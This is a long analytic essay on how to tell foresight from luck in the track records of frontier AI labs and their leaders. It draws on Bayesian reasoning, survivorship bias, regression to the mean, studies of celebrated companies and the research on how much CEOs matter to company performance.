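# Separating foresight from luck in the track records of AI labs and their leaders

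## What does a track record say about foresight?

A track record is the full set of a person's or an organisation's past predictions, decisions and results, including the failures. People rely on track records when they cannot check a judgement directly, as when a patient picks a surgeon or an investor picks a fund manager. This now matters for public policy on artificial intelligence, because the few executives who run the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also advise governments on how dangerous those models are. Several of them became known for betting early that training larger neural networks on more data and computing power would keep producing large gains (the scaling bet). They were right, but it is harder to say how much that shows about their judgement of risk.

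Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for example, was previously vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he outlined a law for frontier labs with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the labs, speed limits to stop AI systems from improving their own successors in a runaway loop, and a slower pace for the whole field. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds two details: a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one, and government authority to block training or releases. Amodei writes that he has worked in AI since 2014 and on its risks since 2016. He concedes that Anthropic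 has made many mistakes in trying to lead the field and make it safer at the same time, but writes that "in my view our track record validates the overall strategy".

On the same day, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. VandeHei and Allen take the two statements as an admission that the builders do not trust themselves or each other. That reading has some merit, since evaluators and legal powers would reduce the need for trust. But a government still has to decide whether these executives have judged the size of the danger correctly and whether the rules they favour are good. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford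 but start-ups cannot.

Amodei's sentence about validation is also hard to test. He describes Anthropic's aim as lowering the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist, and nobody can observe that world. Anthropic's commercial success is equally consistent with the strategy having lowered the risk and with a strong competitor having sped everyone up, a tension Amodei acknowledges. He also offers more direct evidence. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This would be substantial evidence if the other companies confirmed it.

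### Good bets that lose and bad bets that win

Suppose a ticket costs $100 and pays $300 half the time. It returns $150 on average, so buying it is a good decision even though half the buyers lose their money. A second ticket has the same price and prize but wins one time in five. It returns $60 on average, so buying it is a mistake, but a fifth of buyers end up $200 richer.

Suppose 100 people choose the better of two tickets and 100 choose the worse. If 50 of the first group and 20 of the second win, then 20 of the 70 winners chose badly and 50 of the 130 losers chose well. Annie Duke, a retired professional poker player, calls judging a choice by its payout "resulting", according to Wharton's *How to Learn from Wins and Losses and Other Lessons from Poker*. Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026) says statisticians do it too, even in scientific and clinical work. One of the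 examples on Duke's website comes from the 2015 Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. Seattle coach Pete Carroll called for a pass instead of a run close to the goal line. The other team intercepted it, and many pundits blamed the decision rather than bad luck.

Duke contrasts poker with chess, where the result depends mostly on the players' moves, so a loss is informative about how well someone played. The strategy of an AI lab looks more like poker, but a founder's record is harder to judge than a professional card player's. The card player's luck evens out somewhat over thousands of hands, whereas a founder starts very few labs.

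Winning is still evidence of a good choice. In the example, half of all buyers hold the good ticket, but 50 of the 70 winners (71%) do. The strength of this evidence depends on how often bad choices also win.

### Four sources of success

A lab can succeed through foresight, good execution, advantages it already held, or luck, and most successes mix them.

Foresight is the ability to judge what will happen better than others do, using the information available beforehand. *Strategic Factor Markets* (Barney, 1986) explains why foresight can be profitable. To carry out a strategy, a firm must first acquire resources, such as staff and equipment. If every bidder knows what those resources will be worth, competition raises the price to that value and the buyer earns only normal returns. Higher returns require bidders with different expectations. By this reasoning, a lab that hired researchers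 and bought computing power before its rivals believed in scaling could have got them cheaply. But a buyer with poor reasons and a lucky hunch would have got them at the same price, so the low price alone is not evidence of foresight.

Execution is skill and effort in carrying out a plan, whoever thought of it. Two labs may hold the same view of scaling while only one manages to train a reliable model and turn it into a product people pay for. This ability is real and probably lasting. It is much better evidence of whether a lab could carry out a difficult safety programme than of whether its leaders would notice in time that they needed one.

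A company may already have advantages such as money, data centres, reputation and staff. Barney treats such advantages, including access to cheaper capital, as differences in expectations in another form. A later paper, *Strategic factor markets: Bargaining, scarcity, and resource complementarity*, disputes this, arguing that a firm can profit without better expectations if a new resource fits what it already owns better than it fits what its rivals own. For example, a company with its own data centres may gain more from a team of AI researchers than a company that must rent them. The second view seems more useful here because it separates a company's existing advantages from the accuracy of its expectations.

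Luck is the part of a result due to factors the person neither controlled nor could have foreseen. Management scholars have rarely studied it. Liu and De Rond (2016), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, found the word "luck" in only about 2% of the articles in six leading journals of their field. Yet chance alone can be enough to produce very large firms. Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, discuss models in which every firm draws its growth rate from the same probability distribution, so that no firm is better than any other. A few giants and many small firms still emerge. We cannot determine from such models whether chance produced a particular giant.

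The sources of success differ in what they imply for the next decision. Luck gives no reason to expect further success. Advantages help while they last, and execution helps with similar tasks. A government that asks an executive about dangers that have not yet appeared is hoping for foresight, but a success alone doesn't show that the executive has it. Reasons and probabilities written down before the event are better evidence.

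### Base rates and likelihood ratios

We can use probability theory to work out how much one success should change an opinion, based on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is how common a trait is in the whole group. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 leaders have good judgement, and that 60% of those 20 succeed, compared with 40% of the other 80. Then 12 leaders with good judgement succeed, and so do 32 without it. Knowing that a leader succeeded therefore raises the probability that they have good judgement from 20% to about 27% (12 of 44), and nearly three quarters of the successful leaders still lack it.

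The same sum is quicker in odds. The base rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.375, which is again a probability of about 27%. (With several pieces of evidence one multiplies by several ratios, taking care not to count the same information twice.)

Now let only 5% of the rest succeed instead of 40%. The 12 good judges who succeed have just 4 others for company, so a successful leader has good judgement with a probability of 12 in 16, or 75%. The likelihood ratio has risen from 1.5 to 12, although the good judges are no better at succeeding than they were. All that has changed is how hard it is to succeed without good judgement. The base rate matters as well:

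| Share of leaders with good judgement | After a success, if 40% of the rest succeed | After a success, if 5% of the rest succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 39% |
| 20% | 27% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |

Much of the disagreement about AI leaders is about that second success rate. Someone impressed by the scaling bet will say that hardly anyone took it seriously in 2015, so a person without foresight would rarely have made it. A sceptic will answer that plenty of people joined well-funded labs for the pay, the colleagues or the intellectual interest, and shared in the success whatever they believed about scaling. Both could be right about different people, which is a reason to do the calculation for each individual rather than for AI leaders as a class.

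A likelihood ratio also applies to only one claim. People with foresight about AI progress may be far more likely to win the scaling bet than people without it. Safety judgement is a different trait. It is skill at estimating how likely and how bad harms from AI are, and at acting well on the estimate. If people with and without safety judgement were about equally likely to win the scaling bet, the ratio for that trait would be close to 1, and the probability that a winner has it would stay close to the base rate.

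People who accept the arithmetic can still put the wrong numbers into it or read too much into the answer, and Liu and De Rond describe several ways this happens. Survivorship bias is drawing conclusions from successes alone because the failures are no longer visible, which makes the success rate look higher than it is. Regression to the mean is the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones when chance played a part, so a leader's next bet will probably go less well than the one that made the leader famous. The halo effect is the tendency to let an overall impression, such as one of commercial success, influence judgements of separate qualities, including a lab's care about safety.

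Liu and De Rond point out that people can mistake luck for skill or skill for luck, and that the sensible amount of doubt depends on which error does more harm. With AI, mistaking skill for luck could also be harmful if it leads a government to dismiss a warning from people who saw the technology coming, so scepticism is not necessarily the safe default.

### Trust in forecasts, decisions and promises

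"Trusting" an AI leader can mean believing the leader's forecasts, accepting the leader's decisions, or relying on the leader's promises.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews makes the case for believing the forecasts by describing his own mistake. At a 2015 conference of effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, he thought the talk of AI risk was a speculative distraction, and he wrote an article saying so. He now thinks he was plainly wrong, and trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more". He calls this a blunt heuristic and notes that the group disagrees a great deal internally. That disagreement makes it hard to defer to the group on safety, because being right together about the importance of AI does not settle which member is right about the danger. His story also has a selection problem,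 because the guests he names, among them Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, have since become prominent, and he says he does not remember everyone he met.

Decisions depend on values as well as forecasts, and a good forecasting record gives no one special authority on questions of value. In October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some harm from AI" for the sake of its benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). A superb forecaster could estimate the harm and the benefit, but deciding how much harm is worth accepting, and who should bear it, requires value judgments. Representative Ro Khanna objected to Altman's position on roughly these grounds, telling Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe."

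Promises depend on whether a company will do what it said once doing so becomes expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds to Amodei's first essay on the subject, from September. He believes Amodei is sincere but expects Anthropic's proposals to be "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way", and observes that Amodei's worries have not delayed the company's plans to go public. Amodei had offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, citing bank supervision as a precedent. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. This was a fair objection to a voluntary scheme, and the November essay partly meets it by asking for a legal duty.

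Both sides can cite Anthropic's conduct that autumn. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. But VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Officials also complained to Curi that Amodei had attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. The company told the government about them on 8 October, and says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had completed its reviews. The dispute over whether that was prompt enough is about candour, and Amodei's early bet on large models does not help settle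 it.

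## How many failed bets lie behind the successes we see?

Estimating how often people succeed without foresight requires counting the losers as well as the winners, and losers are hard to find. Failed firms close or change course, and the business press writes mostly about the firms that remain. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) found that failure is underreported relative to success in general, not only in business.

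Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, calls this the undersampling of failure. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), he showed that it can make a risky practice look like a cause of success even when the practice has no effect on average performance.

### How a risky practice comes to look wise

Suppose 100 labs each spread their money over many lines of research, and each lab earns a return of 10%. Another 100 labs each put all their money into a single line. Half of them earn 50% and half lose 30%, so concentrating the money leaves the average return unchanged at 10%.

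If every lab that lost money then closes, a later observer finds 100 cautious labs with a return of 10% and 50 concentrated labs with a return of 50%, so concentration seems to add 40 percentage points. If the observer studies only the 50 most profitable labs, as a business book might, all of them will have concentrated their money. The observer's figures are accurate, but the conclusion is wrong because they leave out the 50 concentrated labs that closed.

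Denrell argues that observers of surviving firms will tend to rate concentrated spending above diversified spending for this reason, and even unreliable, uninformed practices above reliable, informed ones. Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell got the idea in a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised these founders for persisting after early failures and winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that a person also needs those qualities to fail spectacularly, because a bad project costs most when its founder won't give up and keeps persuading others to pay for it. Founders of AI labs are often praised for the same qualities.

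### Two hundred labs and five coin tosses

Suppose 200 labs each make five independent bets at even odds. The chance of winning all five is 1 in 32, so about six labs will have a perfect record by luck alone, and each could convincingly claim to have foreseen all five outcomes.

Now suppose 20 of the 200 labs are skilled and win each bet 80% of the time. Each skilled lab has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of winning all five bets, so on average 6.6 of them have a perfect record. Of the other 180 labs, an average of 5.6 have one by luck. A lab with a perfect record therefore has about a 54% chance of being skilled, compared with 10% for a lab picked at random. If the skilled labs win only 60% of their bets, that 54% drops to 22%.

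A perfect record is equally good evidence of skill whether there were many labs or few, as long as the proportion of skilled labs is the same. Doubling the number of both kinds doubles the skilled winners and the lucky ones alike, so the 54% doesn't change. With enough labs, at least one is almost certain to look prophetic. But the main reason to look for the failures is that, without them, nobody can estimate how common skill was or how often unskilled labs win, and the calculation needs both numbers.

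It also matters a great deal whether the bets are independent. Suppose all five depend on one question, such as whether larger models will keep improving, so that a lab wins either all of them or none. Then 16 of the 20 skilled labs have perfect records, and so do 90 of the other 180. A perfect record now raises the probability of skill only from 10% to 15%. A lab that trained five ever larger models and succeeded each time is closer to this case than to five separate coin tosses, at least as far as its foresight is concerned. (Each model was still a new test of its engineering.)

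### When longer survival is weaker evidence of skill

A longer competition does not necessarily leave more skilled survivors. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that the average skill of survivors can rise for a while and then fall as the competition continues.

They simulate an industry of 50 firms. A firm's performance is its skill, which is either 1 or 0 with equal probability, plus its luck, which it draws once on entry and keeps. In every period the worst-performing 10% of firms leave, and new firms with an even chance of being skilled replace them. If luck follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If luck instead has a long tail, meaning that enormous strokes of luck are rare but not negligible, the share rises at first but later sinks back towards one half. Firms that have survived 100 periods are then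 less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

This happens because the performance a firm needs in order to survive keeps going up. The table applies their formula to show how likely a firm is to be skilled if its performance exceeds a given level:

| Performance above | Skilled, if luck follows a bell curve | Skilled, if luck has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
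| 10 | almost 100% | 53% |

To exceed 10, an unskilled firm needs luck above 10 and a skilled firm needs luck above 9. If luck follows a bell curve, luck above 9 is vastly more likely than luck above 10, so nearly every firm at that level is skilled. If luck has a long tail, the two are almost equally likely, and one point of skill hardly matters. In this model, extreme success can therefore be weaker evidence of skill than moderate success, but it is never evidence against skill, because the probability that the firm is skilled never drops below its starting value of 50%.

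The share of skilled firms among survivors falls only if luck has a longer tail than skill, past performance carries over strongly into the present, and survival depends on beating other firms, so that the bar keeps rising. If firms draw fresh luck in every period, the share rises steadily, because each period is a new test. Nor does it fall if the bar for survival is fixed. Denrell and colleagues concede that the result may not hold if successful firms spend their profits on becoming more skilled.

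The AI industry fits this model in part. Early success brings a lab money, computing power and researchers, which make later success more likely, and labs compete on relative performance. It is less clear that luck alone can produce extreme results in AI. Denrell and colleagues contrast financial trading, where an unskilled person may have a spectacular year, with the 100-metre sprint, where someone who usually takes 15 seconds will never break ten seconds by luck. Training a frontier model seems more like the sprint, while owning the most popular chatbot seems more like trading. Labs also spend much of their money on research staff. The paradox is therefore a good reason not to assume that the largest lab is the most skilled, but it doesn't show that skill among the leading labs has declined.

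### What the scaling bettors wrote at the time

Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, one of its founders, suggest that the people behind the scaling bet changed their minds more gradually than the usual story holds. In that story, a few people saw early on what larger networks could do and committed to building them.

In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's public announcement, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the field could not yet build AI because it lacked key ideas. Massive computing clusters were worth having, he wrote, but "they play a less important role" than the people who produce such ideas. OpenAI says that two other founders, Altman and Brockman, first planned to raise $100 million. It says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across a wide range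 of domains.

By June 2017 Sutskever was attributing 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. His reason for the change was that engineers had recently learned to link hundreds of processors together, so a lab could run an experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could handle, in about the same time. In a longer argument that July, he wrote that neural networks had been "right all along" and had only lacked modern hardware. He pointed to recent results from Google and Facebook, and asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, at an upfront cost of up to $12 million. He expected that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year.

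That is an explicit bet on computing power, with a date, reasons and a price, but the projects Sutskever had in mind were not the ones that made OpenAI famous. His June update covered the video game Dota 2, the rapid learning of new games, robotics, and self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with one another. It did not name language models trained on ordinary text, though they may have been among the "few more cool smaller projects" he mentioned at the end. In July he expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation".

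In 2017 OpenAI was spreading its effort over several projects. It later disbanded its robotics team and made language models its main business, but it concentrated on language after that work had begun to succeed. Someone who looks only at the result sees a lab that staked everything on one idea. Anyone who concentrates on one project as OpenAI did, without first trying several, is making the mistake Denrell describes.

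The evidence for Amodei's part in the story depends more on memory. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had written a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He said he had listed seven things that matter, including computing power, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training and a goal that can keep scaling, and had argued that clever techniques matter little in comparison. The document wasn't specifically about language models. He also recalls that GPT-1 "had just come out", although OpenAI released it in June 2018. An error of a year would matter little, but a recollection from after the bet paid off is weaker evidence than an email sent at the time.

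He told Patel that when he first saw the effects of scaling in 2019, it was "a 50/50 thing", though he thought it much more likely than others did. So by his own estimate, the bet on scaling could easily have failed. In January 2020 he and his colleagues at OpenAI published measurements showing that language models' errors fell smoothly as model size, data and computing power increased. Anyone who took up the bet after that needed less foresight, because the evidence was public.

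### The rivals

In the summer of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every project in the world working towards AGI. They found 72. One of them, Cyc, had been building a huge store of hand-written common-sense knowledge since 1984. Soar and ACT-R, both at American universities, modelled the overall structure of human thought. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both in Lausanne, were simulating brains, and they were among the four largest projects, alongside DeepMind and OpenAI. An observer in 2020 could not have told from size alone which of the four would soon lead the field.

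Of 70 projects active in 2017, 13 had stopped by 2020. Several ended when the academic in charge moved to other work or retired. Microsoft bought another, the Montréal company Maluuba, and dissolved it. But a takeover isn't always a failure. DeepMind became one of the leading labs after Google bought it in 2014.

The survey's own figures suggest that it missed failed projects. An earlier survey found 45 projects in 2017, and 12 of them (27%) were inactive three years later. In 2020 a wider search found 25 more projects that had existed in 2017, and only one of those (4%) had stopped. Fitzgerald and colleagues doubt that they missed many dead projects, since profiles on the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub usually stay online. The later finds were also mostly private companies, which may have lasted longer than university projects. But a gap this wide suggests that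 searching afterwards mainly finds survivors. If the projects missed in 2017 stopped at the same rate as the original 45, about eight dead projects are missing from the count.

### How many independent bets were there?

The 72 projects can't simply stand in for the 200 labs in the example, because most were too small to make the scaling bet at all. They show how many routes to AGI people were trying, not how often scaling failed. They also represent fewer than 72 separate judgements, because Henry Markram initiated both brain simulations in Lausanne and Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET.

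The winners were even more closely connected. Amodei was at OpenAI when he wrote his document, and he founded Anthropic with colleagues from there. Musk received Sutskever's emails about computing power in 2017, six years before he started his own lab, xAI. The success of these three companies is therefore closer to one correct judgement about computing power than to three. Google is a better candidate for a second, independent bet. Sutskever cited its results as evidence and estimated that Google Brain, one of its research groups, already had around 100,000 GPUs. So OpenAI was far from alone in valuing computing power, although few others were willing to devote so much of it to language models.

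Few labs made large bets on scaling, and there was probably no large group that did so and vanished, so survivorship bias is a weaker objection here than it is for restaurants or fund managers. But a single win at roughly even odds could easily be luck, even if few others tried and failed.

Written reasons help separate foresight from luck, but they are not enough, since the people behind Cyc and Blue Brain had them too. The bet also has to succeed for the reasons its maker gave. Sutskever's bet on computing power did. He changed his mind in response to evidence he could name and explained why larger experiments would matter, and the leading labs did go on to spend rapidly growing sums on hardware. Luck is a poor explanation for that, but a much better one for OpenAI having a language project under way when language turned out to be where scaling produced results soonest, because Sutskever's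 emails point towards games and robots.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish and blacked out parts of them, so they could be a flattering selection. But it was trying to win an argument about who had wanted a for-profit company, and it left in some forecasts that now look bad. One was that OpenAI would "completely solve" the problem of adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a neural network, by the end of August 2017. Researchers are still working on that problem. A fairer test would compare Sutskever's emails with equally confident ones from the projects that lost, but those projects have had little reason to publish theirs.

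## How much of a long winning run is skill?

People who trust the leaders of AI labs usually point to more than one success. The labs have trained a series of models that worked, and the companies have kept growing. A run of successes is better evidence of skill than a single success if each one is an independent test. The run is much weaker evidence if luck lasts for years, or if the first success funds the second.

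### Why extreme results are followed by ordinary ones

Suppose each firm's result is the sum of its skill, which stays the same, and its luck, which changes every year. Half the firms have skill worth 10 points more than the average, and half have skill worth 10 points less. Luck adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. The quarter of firms that are both skilled and lucky then score 20 points above average. The next year, half of them are lucky again and score 20, and the other half score 0. Their average falls from 20 to 10 even though their skill hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Firms with terrible results tend to improve for the same reason, so a manager who takes over after a terrible year will often appear to have rescued the firm.

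The size of the fall depends on reliability, the share of the variance in results that reflects lasting differences in skill. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, skill and luck each have a variance of 100 and results have a variance of 200, so the reliability is 0.5 and the leaders keep half their lead.

The general rule follows from the same assumptions. For each extra point in a firm's result, the best straight-line estimate of its skill rises by the covariance of skill and results (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of results. Since luck is unrelated to skill, that covariance is just the variance of skill, and the ratio is the reliability. Therefore:

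estimated skill = group average + reliability × (result − group average)

This correction is called shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards the group average. If a firm's result is two standard deviations above average, a level that only about 2% of firms exceed, its estimated skill is 0.6 standard deviations above average with a reliability of 0.3, and 1.6 with a reliability of 0.8. These are also the best forecasts of its next result, so we should expect the firm to beat about 73% of its rivals next time in the first case and about 95% in the second.

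Even a result with low reliability is informative. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, the firm whose result has a reliability of 0.3 still has about a 90% chance of being more skilled than average. The average of ten such results has a reliability of about 0.8 if the luck in each is independent, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If the same stroke of luck affects all ten results, together they are no more informative than one.

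Applying the formula to the head of an AI lab requires a group average and a reliability, and both are hard to find. The answer depends on whether the group is all technology founders or only those who ran well-funded AI labs. Estimating reliability requires several results from each of many leaders. Polson and Scott, in *Good, great, or lucky?*, developed a version of shrinkage for screening large numbers of firms at once, but there are only a handful of frontier labs.

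### What happened to the celebrated companies

Two business bestsellers provide a test. *In Search of Excellence* (1982), by Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, praised 43 American companies. *Built to Last* (1994), by Jim Collins and Jerry Porras, praised 18 that had done well for decades. Both books picked companies with outstanding results, so we should expect most of those companies to have done less well afterwards.

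*Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) followed the 43 "excellent" companies and the *Built to Last* companies for five years after the studies ended. Only a third of the "excellent" companies grew faster than the stock market. Of the 35 with available profit figures, 5 became more profitable and 30 became less profitable. More than half of the *Built to Last* companies failed to match the market, and profitability rose at 5, fell at 11 and stayed the same at one.

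Rosenzweig accepts that some decline was to be expected, but thinks this one was too fast and too widespread for the books to have found the causes of lasting success. The books' explanations are doubtful anyway, because they relied heavily on articles and interviews coloured by the companies' success. But if each company had started two standard deviations above average, most would have declined even if most of their lead was lasting. About 7% would have improved on their earlier result with a reliability of 0.3, and only about 25% with a reliability of 0.8. In the two groups of companies, 14% (5 of 35) and 29% (5 of 17) actually improved. The starting point of two standard deviations is a guess, so we can't infer the reliability from these figures, but counting rises and falls exaggerates how much of the companies' success was luck.

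Shareholder returns are an even worse test, because investors pay more for shares in a company they admire, so it can remain excellent and still return no more than the market. In McKinsey's *What happened to the world’s “greatest” companies?*, Chris Bradley tracked the companies from these two books and from Collins's later *Good to Great* for 15 to 20 years after publication. Together they beat the market index by 1.7%, apparently per year. But eight companies beat it by more than 5% while twice as many fell short by more than 5%, and almost all of the margin disappears without the four best performers. Bradley concludes that being well run helped, but that being on the right side of a large trend mattered far more. For instance, Intel grew with the personal computer, while admired makers of older kinds of computer, such as Wang and DEC, did not survive the change.

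### How long a run rules out chance

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, worked out how many long runs of high performance to expect if no firm had any special quality. They describe an earlier version of the method in the Ivey Business Journal article *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio*. For each year from 1966 to 2006, they ranked companies traded on US exchanges, more than 17,000 in all, by return on assets (profit as a share of what a company owns). After adjusting for industry, size and other factors, they divided the companies into tenths and counted how often companies moved between tenths.

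A company in the top tenth had a 49% chance of staying there the next year. The researchers then simulated every company's history 1,000 times, randomly choosing which tenth it fell in each year, with odds set by observed frequencies like this one.

A company now in the top tenth has about a 49% chance of staying there each year, and so about a 1 in 600 chance of staying there for the next nine years (0.49^9). If companies drew a new rank at random each year, the chance would be one in a billion. With thousands of companies in the market, some will stay in the top tenth for a decade and look brilliant without being unusual in any way.

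The researchers therefore set a demanding standard. It would be surprising for any one company to spend four years out of ten in the top tenth, but so many companies have ten years of data that over half of those passing this test would be false positives. To keep false positives below 10%, the researchers required a company with ten years of data to be in the top tenth every year. A company with 41 years of data needed 15 years in the top tenth, and the drug company Merck had 22. The researchers also checked the companies praised in 11 studies of business success. They could classify 150 of them, and 30 passed, including 3 of 13 from *In Search of Excellence* and 2 of 14 from *Built to Last*.

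Skill may still have helped the 120 companies that failed the test. The loaded die is based on the movements of real companies, and skill is presumably one reason they stay near the top. The simulation therefore counts an ordinary amount of lasting skill as chance. Even so, the 2012 study found more long-term top performers than the simulation could account for, which is good evidence that some companies really are better than others for a long time.

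Anthropic began in 2021, so it could not pass a ten-year test however good it is. Return on assets is also a poor measure of a young company that is spending heavily to grow. We can't rule out chance for the labs this way, so we need other evidence.

### How much chief executives matter

A company's success may last and still owe little to its leader. Management researchers have argued for decades about the "CEO effect", the share of variation in company performance due to who the chief executive is. They usually take many companies' yearly returns on assets and calculate how much of the variation is associated with the year, then the industry, then the company. They count any further variation associated with changes of chief executive as the CEO effect.

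In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) argued that variance decomposition attributes chance variation in profits to chief executives. Fitza replaced the real profits with random numbers and left the companies, years and chief executives unchanged. No chief executive could have affected these numbers, but the method still attributed an average of 13.3% of the variation to chief executives, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation was clearly more than chance.

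This happens because most chief executives serve for only a few years, and the average of five or six random numbers is rarely zero. We can check this against the main reply to Fitza, *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017), which used 20,348 yearly results from 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies. A model with a variable for every company needs another 2,228 variables to distinguish the chief executives. In random data, each of these accounts for about 1/20,348 of the variation on average, so together they account for about 11%. Quigley and Graffin got the same figure when they repeated Fitza's test.

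They argued that the right response was to use statistics that correct for the number of variables. They applied a standard adjustment to the original method and also used a multilevel model, which accounts for yearly results being grouped by chief executive, and chief executives by company and industry.

| Method | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original test | 17.7% | 13.3% |
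| Quigley and Graffin's repeat | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The repeat, adjusted for the number of variables | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

This is a convincing answer to Fitza's first test, but it deals only with luck that changes every year. Quigley and Graffin concede that a chief executive may get the credit for a product developed under a predecessor, or the blame for an old scandal. They expect such luck to cancel out over many chief executives and have no net effect on the estimate, because it makes some ordinary leaders look remarkable and some remarkable leaders look ordinary. But luck cancels out only in the average, and the CEO effect measures how widely results vary between chief executives. If luck is unrelated to ability, its variance is added to the variance of ability, so luck that lasts as long as a chief executive's tenure makes the CEO effect look larger than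 it is.

*How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2017) replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. *The CEO effect and performance variation over time* (Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt, 2023) used a multilevel model in which one year's performance carries over into the next. It found Fitza's conclusion unwarranted and rejected recent findings of a much larger effect as spurious. The best-known of the large estimates comes from a technique introduced in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014). *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) broadly reproduced the technique's high estimate in a larger sample, but adjusting for the number of variables reduced it markedly.

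Prediction is a harder test, and more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a leader. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* used 20 years of data on 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives to test whether knowing who was in charge improved predictions on data the models had not seen. Across close to 100 models, it hardly did. *Contextualized CEO Effect* argues in response that the useful information is in text. Including written descriptions of chief executives' backgrounds and their firms' circumstances added 3.54 percentage points to the share of variation that could be predicted. Some of that gain may come from the descriptions of the firms.

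The evidence suggests that chief executives do affect profits, but probably by less than the 21.8% estimate. The exact figure matters less than the long dispute over it might suggest, because even at 21.8%, most of the above-average profit in a very good year would come from other sources. The CEO effect can serve as the reliability in the shrinkage formula, with one year's profit as the result and the leader's contribution as the skill. After a year two standard deviations above average, an effect of 5% implies that the chief executive contributed 0.1 standard deviations, and an effect of 21.8% implies 0.44.

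Leaders may have more influence over how a company behaves. AOM Insights' *The CEO Effect* (2023) reports that chief executives account for nearly a third of the variation in how companies handle social responsibility. If the same is true of safety practices at AI labs, who runs a lab matters a good deal. But the figure measures only how much leaders differ, not whether those with the best commercial records are more responsible.

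### When success pays for more success

When early success brings resources that make later success more likely, a lucky start can produce a long run of good results. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) shows that someone who fails and then succeeds can be a better bet than someone who succeeds twice.

In their simplest model, people are of high or low quality in equal numbers, and each person makes two attempts. On the first attempt, 60% of high-quality people succeed and 40% of low-quality people do. A success brings money and contacts, which help the weaker group most, so the success rates on the second attempt are 70% and 59.5%. A failure uses up resources, and only good people can cope without them. After a failure, 50% of high-quality people succeed but only 5% of low-quality people. With 1,000 people of each kind, the results are:

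| Record | High quality | Low quality | Share of high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 420 | 238 | 64% |
| Failure, success | 200 | 30 | 87% |
| Success, failure | 180 | 162 | 53% |
| Failure, failure | 200 | 570 | 26% |

The likelihood ratios explain the reversal. A first success is 1.5 times as likely for a high-quality person, but a second is only about 1.2 times as likely, because after one success nearly everyone has what they need to succeed again. A success after a failure is ten times as likely for a high-quality person, which more than offsets the failure as evidence of their quality.

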